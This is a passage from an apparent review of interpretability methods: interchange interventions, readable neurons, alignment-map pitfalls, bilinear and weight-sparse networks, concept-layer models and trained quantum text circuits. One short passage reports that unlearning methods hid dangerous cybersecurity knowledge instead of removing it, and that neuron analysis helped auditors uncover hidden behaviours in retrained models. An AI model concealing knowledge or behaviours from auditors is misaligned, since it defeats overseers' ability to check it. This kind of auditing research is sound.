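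Across 50 questions of this kind, altering a single "say a capital" neuron changed most answers from the capital to the state. This is the diagram surgery that Tull and colleagues describe, except that the researchers had to find and name the boxes first. They also chose the 23 neurons by hand because their descriptions made sense, which favours a simple explanation, and the other 234 may be doing something less simple.

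### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Causal abstraction makes the comparison between a network and an explanation more exact. The explanation is an algorithm with named intermediate steps, and the network implements it if changing a step always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a network that receives four numbers and decides whether the two pairs are alike, in the sense that both match or neither does. The proposed algorithm first checks whether the first pair matches, then checks the second pair, and then compares the results. For the first pair, the network has two neurons:

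max(0, x₁ − x₂)  and  max(0, x₂ − x₁)

They are equal, with both at 0, exactly when the two numbers match. So these neurons together should correspond to the algorithm's first step.

To test this, we run the network on (0, 0, 1, 1), where both pairs match and the answer is yes. We also run it on (0, 1, 1, 1), where the first pair doesn't match. Then we copy the two neurons' activations from the second run into the first. If the algorithm is right, the network should now answer no, as if the first pair didn't match. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

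In a large network, a step of the algorithm may not correspond to particular neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back to activations. Distributed alignment search learns the map, usually a rotation, by trying to make the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

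*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) uses functors to describe post-hoc interpretation. In its terms, researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for a version of the network in which concepts that overlap in the original have separate representations. DisCoCat's designers can therefore use the same mathematics as post-hoc researchers, but the designers choose the functor, while the researchers have to show that one exists.

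### Single neurons turn out to be more readable

Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons seemed unreadable. Even by its most generous measure, an automated project at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons. Nick Cammarata (2026), who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field gave up on neurons too early.

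Cammarata looks separately at a neuron's positive and negative activations, which the essay calls its poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, the estimates were:

| Share of poles | What they do |
|---|---|
| about 90% | one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| about 7% | two related jobs |
| about 2–4% | not yet understood |

Many of the apparently unrelated things a neuron detects have a common origin. One neuron started by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" during training, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected an arbitrary mix of things.

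As Cammarata says, the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and the essay is presented as a working hypothesis. The figure is also hard to compare with the 1.7% because both the models and the tools have changed.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the running total as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

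They also answer two objections to interpreting neurons. One is that representations change from layer to layer, but they find that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. The other is that facts are spread over many neurons. They agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but find that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

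A good description of a neuron should also let us predict what the neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is rarely about the same subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with guesses based on the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

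Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, which increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while their number rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is readable, a person has to read more of them to follow a larger model's calculation.

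### Any algorithm on any network

The most serious objection concerns the alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to almost any network that solves it. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
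- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- every output can be produced from some activations in every layer
- the network is large enough to have room for the algorithm's steps
- the network solves the task

The map can then work like an enormous lookup table. Because every input produces different activations, the map can identify which two inputs are involved in a swap. It then converts the swapped coordinates into activations that produce the output the algorithm specifies. The match is perfect, but only because the map has carried out the algorithm's computation.

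Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They tested an algorithm that checks whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then picks the other. With a complex map, they matched this algorithm with 100% accuracy to language models whose parameters were still random. These models could not do the task, so they could not have been using the algorithm.

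One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which are too simple to hold a lookup table. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, which is what one would hope. But linear maps can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way, and there is growing evidence that networks do this. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

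Another reply is to test the map on new cases. The complex maps did badly on names not in their training data, so they had not found a general rule. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which maps to allow.

A third option is to swap neurons directly, without learning a map, if neurons are the right units. This would remove the freedom to choose a map, which the theorem relies on, although researchers would still choose which neurons to swap. In a small network that Sutter and colleagues trained to compare pairs, swapping neurons directly generally gave the lowest accuracy, but the recent findings on neurons come from much larger models.

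Linear maps can also mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Suppose that a network stores the gender of a sentence's subject in a neuron that nothing else uses, as −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". It stores the form of the next verb separately, as −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". A linear map can replace these two numbers with their sum and their difference:

| | Gender | Verb | Sum | Difference |
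|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man next to the counter | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| The woman next to the counter | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| The man's sentence with the woman's sum | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

In the last row, the verb's number has become positive, so the network writes "are". The swap makes the network appear to use gender to choose between "is" and "are", although it never uses the gender neuron. This mistake is easy to catch because the unchanged network writes "is" after "woman". It would be harder to catch if the false explanation also predicted the network's normal behaviour. The paper reports such features in real language models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

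In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare misleading explanations of neural networks to a false result from a brain scan. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner, and a standard analysis found activity that seemed to be related to the people's emotions. The analysis had run so many comparisons that some looked significant by chance. Méloux and colleagues note that several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of random networks. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against alternatives.

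### What the analysis can assure

A careful analysis can show that part of a network affects a particular behaviour, and by how much, on the kinds of input tested. This can reveal things that the network's answers don't. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Examining neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. Neurons were less useful for detecting harmful text, where they beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

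None of this requires a complete explanation of the model, and few researchers claim to have one. Arora and colleagues say that even a reasonably full circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully but now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

Interpretation after training is weakest on inputs that nobody has tried. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that an original aim of interpretability research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description of a neuron based on the texts already known to activate it may not cover an important text that the model meets later. The diagram of a text circuit can rule out some influences before anyone tests the model, whereas researchers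 have to measure which paths a transformer uses.

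## The case for networks that learn composable parts

Some researchers want a network to learn its own parts from data, but with arithmetic that people can decompose exactly. This differs from both imposing a grammar on the model and searching for structure in whatever training produces. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) prefer extracting the concepts that models learn naturally to forcing particular concepts on them.

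Gauderis and colleagues supply a theory for this approach. They doubt that layers and attention heads are the natural parts of a network, because one step of a calculation can span several layers, and one layer can contain several steps. An analyst may therefore have to divide the network differently before explaining it, and needs to know which divisions are allowed and which are better.

### Two routes to one explanation

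They start from the compositional model of Tull and colleagues, in which a functor F assigns a calculation to each box of a diagram. One can explain a box f by its place in the diagram, written I_S(f), or by the calculation it performs, written I_C(F(f)). The two explanations must agree:

I_S(f) = I_C(F(f)).

If part of a network is labelled "detects negation" but its weights make it respond to any short word, the label fails as an explanation. Explaining a network only by its behaviour has a different weakness, because two networks that reach the same answers by different steps would get the same explanation.

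The explanation must also be detailed enough that a reader can reproduce the box's calculation to within an agreed error. "Detects negation" is too vague if it doesn't specify how the box handles "hardly". The error depends on the texts used to measure it, so an explanation can be faithful for news reports but not for contracts.

Many explanations could pass these tests, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They measure length in bits, following a principle from statistics called minimum description length:

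bits to describe what the model computes = bits for the explanation + bits to correct its errors.

The bits for the explanation measure its complexity, and the bits for the corrections measure how unfaithful it is. Statisticians usually minimise the sum, because their data are noisy. An analyst who has the network's parameters can check every error, so Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the errors and look for the shortest explanation within that limit.

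The length of an explanation includes the description of the diagram and its numbers, which a computer can measure, and whatever is needed to connect the parts to human concepts, which depends on the reader.

### The same function with fewer numbers

Compressive refinement redraws a model as simpler parts without changing its function. Suppose a layer turns 100 inputs into 100 outputs with a single matrix, which has 10,000 numbers. An analyst notices that the matrix has the form

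M = [[A, 0], [0, B]],

where A and B are blocks of 50 rows and 50 columns. The other 5,000 numbers are zeros. Replacing M with two separate boxes gives the same output for every input and takes only 5,000 numbers. The new diagram also proves that the inputs to A cannot affect the outputs of B, which the single box hid.

Trained networks rarely have their zeros in such convenient places, but a change of coordinates may reveal them. Each output of the matrix [[3, 1], [1, 3]] depends on both inputs, but the matrix multiplies the sum of the inputs by 4 and their difference by 2, so it has two independent parts when written in terms of sums and differences. The neighbouring layers can often absorb the change of coordinates.

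Gauderis and colleagues work through a classifier that uses 64 input features to choose between two animals and between two colours. They charge 8 bits for each number and 16 for each box or wire:

| Diagram | Numbers | Boxes and wires | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| one matrix | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| animal and colour parts share a box | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| colour part reads only its own inputs | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

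The last step removes one wire and the eight numbers that read from it. The function stays the same only if that wire contributed nothing to the choice of colour.

Merging the shared box with the animal part would lower the count further. The shared box now feeds only that part, and both are linear, so multiplying them together leaves 128 numbers and a total of 1,136 bits. The definition of refinement allows this because it only requires the whole network to compute the same function, but the merge erases a step that the original classifier carried out. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the more freely one redraws a network, the harder it becomes to trace the new parts back to the old ones. Training a network that separates easily into parts avoids much of this problem, because the analyst then explains the network itself rather than a replacement.

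### When short isn't clear

A description can be short but unreadable, like a zip file. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a parsimony criterion: a refinement improves the explanation only if it shortens the diagram by at least as many bits as it adds to the description connecting the parts with human concepts. The last step in the table shortens the diagram by 80 bits, but the old diagram would be better if the new parts took 100 more bits to explain.

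Proponents expect a gain because of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned how something works. For example, a network that recognises animals well probably relies on features like legs and fur, so removing everything redundant should leave parts that correspond to those features.

They build this belief into the way they count bits, by giving shorter codes to forms they expect people to understand, such as diagrams with few connections. If the code ranks models in the same order as people's understanding does, every compression makes a model easier to understand. This is a theorem, but the difficulty is then in choosing the code, and only experiments with readers could show that a code has the right order.

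If the conjecture is false for some network, compressing it with an ordinary code may produce compact parts that nobody can name. With an ideal code, no compression would succeed, which Gauderis and colleagues say would show that the parts have no simpler interpretation. In practice, failure to compress the network could also mean that the analyst missed a good way to redraw it.

The number of parts could also be a problem. Proponents cite a theorem that any efficiently computable function splits into functions with few inputs each, and that the number of these functions grows only as a power of the problem's size. But a computer chip is already split this way into logic gates, and although each gate is easy to understand, a diagram of billions of them wouldn't explain how a spreadsheet works.

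The paper is purely theoretical. Its animal classifier is a counting exercise, and Gauderis and colleagues trained no networks to test the theory. Evidence on whether learned parts are readable has to come from architectures that people have built.

### Bilinear layers

The small network in each layer of a transformer applies a curved function to its numbers, which makes it hard to rearrange. Many current models use a gated version,

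P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)),

where W, V and P are matrices, σ is the curved function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A bilinear layer simply leaves out σ. If w and v are the rows of W and V that belong to one neuron, the neuron computes

(w · x)(v · x) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢvⱼ xᵢxⱼ.

The products wᵢvⱼ form a table of how strongly each pair of inputs interacts, and the tables for all the neurons form a tensor with three indices. A transitive verb in DisCoCat is also a tensor with three indices, but it takes two different nouns, while the layer takes two copies of the same vector. Copying is the only nonlinear step, so linear algebra applies to everything after it.

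Take w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). Both rows mix the two inputs, but the neuron computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂², in which the inputs don't interact at all. In general, any output of a bilinear layer can be rewritten as

Σᵢ λᵢ(uᵢ · x)²,

where each uᵢ is a pattern, called an eigenvector, and λᵢ is its strength. No term involves two patterns, so one can study them one at a time. The rewriting uses only the layer's weights and holds for every input, including those that nobody has tried.

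Pearce and colleagues tested this on a puzzle with a known answer. A network had to output yes if an image resembled either a hidden picture of a handwritten 1 or its negative. Other researchers had worked out the rule from an ordinary network, using several methods and a hint about what to look for. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, a single pattern accounted for nearly all of the network's output, and it matched the hidden picture. The negative also counts because reversing the sign of uᵢ · x doesn't change its square.

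They also examined a bilinear language model and found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". They used sparse autoencoders to define the circuit's inputs and outputs, so the weights describe exactly how the features interact, but the features themselves are approximate. Bilinear layers matched gated ones when trained for the same time and did slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data.

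Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, stacked such layers into networks called χ-nets, which classify the digits in photographs of house numbers. Their algorithm rewrites the whole stack and ranks its internal dimensions by importance. In a three-layer network with 256 dimensions per layer, they could delete about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. The simplified network contained recognisable edge detectors and rough digits. χ-nets with one to four layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. With three layers, the accuracies were 85.4% for the χ-net and 87.3% for the ordinary network.

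The network may have been readable partly because it had learned something simple. In its first two layers, about 90% of the strength of the interactions came from inputs multiplied by a constant, which is ordinary addition. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret. Each bilinear layer doubles the highest power in the formula, so three layers can multiply eight inputs together. With 256 inputs, the full formula can have more than 500 trillion terms. The algorithm avoids writing them out, but a person can understand the network only if most of them are negligible.

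Language models of this kind have grown. *When Are Two Networks the Same* (2026) also makes the arithmetic of attention bilinear, in a two-layer language model with fewer than 3 million parameters. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes models with 500 million parameters that needed about 4% more data to match ordinary ones. Its author estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. These figures measure how well the models predict text, and nobody has yet broken a model of that size into parts that people can read. Companies also can't convert their existing models exactly. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that gated layers remain the default and that bilinear ones require training from scratch.

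### Networks with most connections missing

Another way to get readable parts is to let each one connect to very few others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

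They then wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicts text equally well.

One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
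2. When the string is about to end, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type from the other neuron.

Gao and colleagues replaced all activations outside the circuits with averages and found that the circuits were still enough for the tasks. Removing the circuits from the full network badly damaged performance.

A better test came from a task in which the network must close the brackets of either a simple list or a list inside another list. The circuit measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the network would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Post-hoc descriptions seldom provide this kind of evidence, a correct prediction of a mistake on inputs outside the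 original test.

The circuits describe only part of what their components do. The quotation-mark task uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. The problem is worse for the bracket circuit, where six components have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt they could have traced it without examples of the task. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines individual weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving ones have an understandable role, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

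Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes it both more capable and more readable, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They hope instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and learn from them what to look for in larger ones. They have also begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between their activations. Those translations would need the same scrutiny as any other post-hoc method.

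### Adding up word senses

Sparse models make connections readable. An earlier design, the Backpack, does the same for words. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave each word 16 vectors, called senses, which stay the same in every context. At position i in a text, the model adds up the senses of all the words so far:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ.

Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of the word at position j, and α is a weight that depends on the whole text so far. The model applies a linear map to oᵢ to score each possible next word, so one can calculate exactly which words a sense favours. One sense of "science" favours "fiction", and another favours "replication". Context changes a sense's weight but not which words it favours.

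Composable parts make editing predictable. Hewitt and colleagues changed the senses of "MacBook" so that the model associated the computer with HP, and the model then wrote about HP's new machines. They also found a sense of words like "CEO" and "nurse" that carried gender stereotypes, and weakening it reduced the bias in a limited test.

A Backpack with 170 million parameters predicted text about as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million. It did better on a test that requires a long context but worse on a test of grammar, scoring 76.3% against 81.9%. The lower grammar score may be because a Backpack can use word order only through the weights α, which an ordinary 124-million-parameter transformer computes. A Backpack is therefore the reverse of DisCoCat, in that its contents are readable but the reason for a given combination is as obscure as in any transformer.

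### Named concepts in a large model

The largest of these models, Steerling-8B from Guide Labs, has 8 billion parameters. It fills in blanked-out words in blocks instead of always writing the next word. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe inserting a concept layer between an otherwise fairly ordinary transformer and the final step that scores words.

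They first built a library of 33,732 concepts, with names and descriptions, and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. The concept layer splits the transformer's vector h into three parts,

h = k + u + ε,

where k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, u is a weighted sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without names, and ε is the remainder. Because scoring is linear, each word's score splits the same way. A score of 5 might consist of 3 from named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder.

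The split is exact only because ε is defined as whatever is left over, so the sum would be right for any k and u in any network. It is useful because training rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts and randomly drops the remainder so that the model can't rely on it. By the paper's measure, concepts, including unnamed ones, account for about 88% of the size of the contributions to a score. Removing the remainder would have raised the figure to 100%, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because the model lost too much ability without it.

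The names can also be wrong. A concept called "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, and the arithmetic would then give the correct contribution under a misleading name. People checked the library by rating how well names fitted lists of words typical of each concept. The library's names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people, but this test covered only 34 concepts. For the trained model, an AI judge rated how well each name matched the words that the concept's vector favours, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

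Fixed names do have one clear advantage over features found after training. *From Found to Designed* (2026), a survey of ways to build concepts into language models, reports that only a fraction of sparse autoencoder features reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder. Steerling's named concepts stay the same when researchers retrain the model, although the vectors that represent them can change.

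On average, Steerling scored within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models differed from Steerling in many ways besides the concept layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the layer's effect. Madsen and colleagues also compared smaller models that differed only in whether they had the layer. They found that it had a small effect on how performance improves with computation, and no sign that it reduces performance more in larger models. The layer takes up 4% of Steerling's parameters.

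It adds little overhead because it leaves most of the network unchanged. Like the early layers of Rudin's bird classifier, the transformer that determines which concepts are active is as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

### What is exact, and from when

All of these designs make some calculation exact, but they differ in what it covers:

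| Model | Exact by design | Still needs analysis or testing |
|---|---|---|
| text circuit | which words can affect which people and things | what the learned boxes do |
| bilinear network | how inputs combine, as a formula | what the patterns mean, and whether few enough matter |
| weight-sparse transformer | which parts have no direct connection | what the parts mean |
| Backpack | what each word sense adds to a score | why the model weights the senses as it does |
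| concept-layer model | what each concept adds to a score | why a concept is active, and whether its name fits |

In the earlier example, "Carol walks north. Alice follows Carol. Bob walks south," a text circuit guarantees before training that Bob can't affect the answer about Alice. With a weight-sparse transformer, we can look after training for a route from Bob's words to the answer, and finding none would prove that Bob can't affect it. But the model uses the same connections for every text, so if it can relate two people in any text, it will probably contain such a route. A concept layer can show how much a concept such as "travel" contributed to the answer, but not whether Bob's sentence activated it.

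The learned designs have the advantage of accepting any text. They need no parser, and no one has to decide beforehand what counts as a part.

The two approaches are also compatible, since grammar could supply a text circuit's wiring while bilinear layers serve as its boxes. When the boxes are ordinary neural networks, testing can't prove a rule such as the one for "follows". With bilinear layers, both sides of the rule would be polynomials, and two polynomials agree everywhere exactly when their coefficients match. For small boxes, a computer could prove the rule by comparing the coefficients. If they differed slightly, it could bound the error for all vectors up to a given length.

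## What trained text circuits learned and what inspection revealed

A text determines how its circuit is wired, but training determines what each box in the circuit does, so researchers have to examine the trained boxes to find out what they do. Duneau and colleagues examined circuits trained on stories about people walking and following one another, and Duneau later examined circuits trained on a standard test of reading comprehension. Both experiments also measured compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, including stories longer than any in the training data.

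### Stories with up to 30 people

In each story in the first experiment, people set off in different directions and then turn, follow one another or go in the opposite direction of someone else. The question is always whether two of them end up going the same way. In one set of stories people walk only north or south, and in the other they use all four compass directions and can also turn left or right.

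The two-direction model learned from about 390 stories, each with two to eight people, in which about a quarter of the sentences connected two people. The test stories had up to 30 people, and in the densest ones more than three quarters of the sentences connected two people.

Duneau and colleagues simplified the task in several ways. All names shared one set of learned numbers, so the model learned only "person" and told people apart by their wires. They also wrote some equations into the models by hand:

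- "X goes in the opposite direction of Y" is the same as "X follows Y. X turns around."
- "Turns around" is the same as "turns left" twice (four-direction model only).
- "Turns right" undoes "turns left" (four-direction model only).

This left the two-direction model with seven things to learn: a person's starting state, the boxes for "walks north", "walks south", "turns around" and "follows", and the two possible answers.

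In exact simulation, the two-direction model answered every question correctly in stories with up to 20 people. Each combination of story size and density usually had 50 stories, and a perfect score on 50 stories has a 95% confidence interval of about 93% to 100%. The four-direction model scored above 80% on stories of the same sizes, compared with 50% for guessing.

Stories with more than 20 people required too much computation to simulate exactly, so Duneau and colleagues ran two-direction stories on H1-1, a trapped-ion quantum computer with 20 qubits. One of the circuits originally needed 108 qubits, mainly because some boxes use a spare qubit each time they occur. It fit on the machine because qubits can be reset and reused once they are no longer needed. They ran 240 stories with 9 to 20 people and 129 with 21 to 30, repeating the circuit for each possible answer 50 times.

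Accuracy did not drop significantly as the number of people grew, but there is little evidence for any particular number. The 129 stories were spread over ten sizes, about 13 per size, and even 13 correct answers out of 13 would have a 95% interval of 75% to 100%. The largest stories were also not a random sample, because only those that could be made to fit in 20 qubits could run. Among these, stories with more people tended to have fewer sentences.

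The four-direction model was less accurate on large stories. Duneau and colleagues tested it on 131 of them in a noisy simulation, and its accuracy fell below 50% at some sizes. They attribute this to the small number of stories at each size and, in one case, to a sample with unusually many stories of a kind the model gets wrong.

A perfect score on small stories did not guarantee success on large ones. Duneau and colleagues trained two-direction models on five different splits of the data. All five chosen models got every training story right, but one did worse than the others on larger stories. The wiring lets the same boxes be reused in a story of any size, but a slight error in a box may not show up in small stories. Duneau and colleagues also used the stories with up to 20 people to choose their final model, so only stories with more than 20 people were a completely fresh test.

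### The comparison with ordinary networks

Duneau and colleagues gave the same task to a small transformer, to an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads one word at a time) and to GPT-4. The approximate accuracies on the two-direction stories were:

| | Training stories | New stories of the same kind | Larger or denser stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text circuit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer | 66% | 58% | 50% |
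| LSTM | 68% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | not trained on them | 50% | 50% |

Duneau and colleagues say that the text circuit can't be fairly compared directly with the transformer and the LSTM. Those two models had to learn 30 names, which made up about 62% of their vocabulary, while the text circuit had only "person". They also lacked the built-in equation for going in the opposite direction, and a few hundred stories is very little data for a transformer. In the abstract of a shorter version of the paper, Duneau and colleagues call the trained networks "small-scale" and the comparison "initial".

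The first column also shows that neither network got much more than two thirds of its own training stories right, so they had barely learned the task. Their failure on larger stories is therefore weak evidence about whether a network that had learned the task could generalise.

Duneau and colleagues tested GPT-4 in April 2024, so the result doesn't show what current models can do. They sent it the stories in batches of 50, and it answered "no" every time for one group of four-direction stories, so the batch format may have hurt its performance. In *Talking quantum circuits* (2024), Quantinuum, the company that built H1-1, leaves better prompts to future work and accepts that newer chatbots may do better.

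### Thirty turns that acted like one

The two-direction task is simple enough that Duneau and colleagues could build a perfect model by hand. In that model, "turns around" swaps north and south, and "follows" replaces the follower's direction with a copy of the leader's. They could then compare each trained box with its ideal counterpart.

The model uses one qubit per person, so its boxes are small enough to draw. A qubit's state can be pictured as a point on a globe. In the trained model, the states for "north" and "south" were close to opposite poles, as they should be, and "turns around" was a rotation of about 180°, which swaps the poles.

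It was not exactly 180°, however. Someone who turns around 30 times should end up facing the original way, but in the model, 30 turns had nearly the same effect as one. If the error reaches 180° after 30 turns, it must be about 6° per turn. The chance of measuring the right direction after an error of θ is cos²(θ/2), so if everything else were perfect, the error would grow like this:

| Turns in a row | Total error | Chance of the right direction |
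|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | 99.7% |
| 5 | 30° | 93% |
| 10 | 60° | 75% |
| 15 | 90° | 50% |
| 30 | 180° | 0% |

The model still answered every question correctly because "follows" pushes the people's states towards the nearer pole, which removes the error while it is still small. The model goes wrong only if someone turns around more than about 15 times without a "follows" in between. Duneau and colleagues found this weakness by looking at a single box, as it was not visible in the accuracy figures.

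The other boxes were close to what their names suggested. After "follows", the follower's direction depended mostly on the leader's and very little on the follower's own earlier direction. Following someone twice had almost the same effect as following them once. The learned answer "same direction" was close to an equal combination of north–north and south–south, and the other answer was close to an equal combination of north–south and south–north.

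### Four directions in one qubit

The trained four-direction model had a more basic problem, which was that it had too few qubits. A qubit can keep only two states perfectly distinct, so the hand-built perfect model for four directions uses two qubits per person. Hardware limits restricted the trained model to one per person.

The trained model placed north near west and south near east, and its "follows" box reduced the four directions to these two groups. As a result, when one person faced north and the other west, the model tended to classify them as going the same way.

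The model still scored above 80% because few stories ended with the two people at right angles. Duneau and colleagues had often connected people with "follows" and "goes in the opposite direction of", which always leave two people facing the same way or opposite ways. This accidentally produced data that rarely exposed the model's weakness.

They checked this explanation by adding a sentence to the end of each story, which changed the correct answer in many cases:

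| Added sentence | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| one person turns left or right | fell |
| one person turns around | stayed about the same |
| one person follows the other, or goes in the opposite direction | rose to 100% |

We would expect this if the model distinguishes only two groups of directions. A quarter turn puts many pairs at right angles, which the model handles poorly, while a half turn makes the angle between the two people no harder to judge. The last two phrases directly set the relation between the two people, whatever happened earlier in the story.

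Inspection showed that the model had not learned to combine four directions, despite its score of over 80%. It also revealed the fault in the data that made the score misleading.

### Measuring composition

Duneau aimed to measure generalisation more systematically, using an extension of task 6 from bAbI, a collection of artificial stories that test basic reading comprehension. In these stories, people move between places and pick up or drop objects. The questions have the form "Is Andrew in the park?", so the objects are only a distraction.

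The tests adapt a list that Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues published in 2020:

- *Productivity* is the ability to handle longer stories than those in training.
- *Systematicity* is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar words. The training stories put only certain people together with certain places, and the test stories include the missing pairs.
- *Substitutivity* is the ability to give the same answer when synonyms replace words, such as "journeyed" for "went".
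- *Overgeneralisation* is the tendency to apply a rule even to exceptions. Duneau deliberately gave some training stories the wrong answer. A model that has learned the rule will answer these stories correctly anyway, while one that memorises will repeat the mistakes.

A fifth property on the list, localism, requires that a part's meaning not depend on what surrounds it. Duneau did not need to measure it because the circuits have it by design, at least for the simple English of these stories.

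For the first three tests, Duneau combines a model's accuracy on two sets of stories, A and B, into a compositionality score. A is usually the training set, and B contains the new or harder stories. For yes-or-no questions,

gap = max(0, accuracy on A − accuracy on B)

score = (1 − 2 × gap) × accuracy on A.

Accuracy was about 0.9 to 0.97 on the training stories and 0.7 to 0.8 on the test stories. If a model scores 0.97 in training and 0.74 in testing, the gap is 0.23 and the compositionality score is (1 − 2 × 0.23) × 0.97 ≈ 0.52. A model that gets every training story right but can only guess on the test stories scores 0.

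The score penalizes a gap between the two accuracies more than it penalizes low accuracy. A model that guesses on both sets has no gap and scores 0.5, nearly as high as the model in the example. A model with accuracies of 0.75 and 0.74 scores about 0.74, although it is no better on the test stories than the example model. Duneau notes that choosing the highest-scoring model sometimes means accepting a lower test accuracy, so one should read the score alongside both accuracies.

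Duneau trained quantum circuits and small neural networks as the boxes of the same diagrams:

| Test | Quantum boxes | Neural boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity (score) | about 0.52 | about 0.52 |
| Substitutivity (score) | about 0.65 | about 0.65 |
| Systematicity (score) | above 0.6 | at most 0.5 |
| Overgeneralisation | mostly ignored wrong answers when they were up to 30% of the data | no clear trend, with more memorising |

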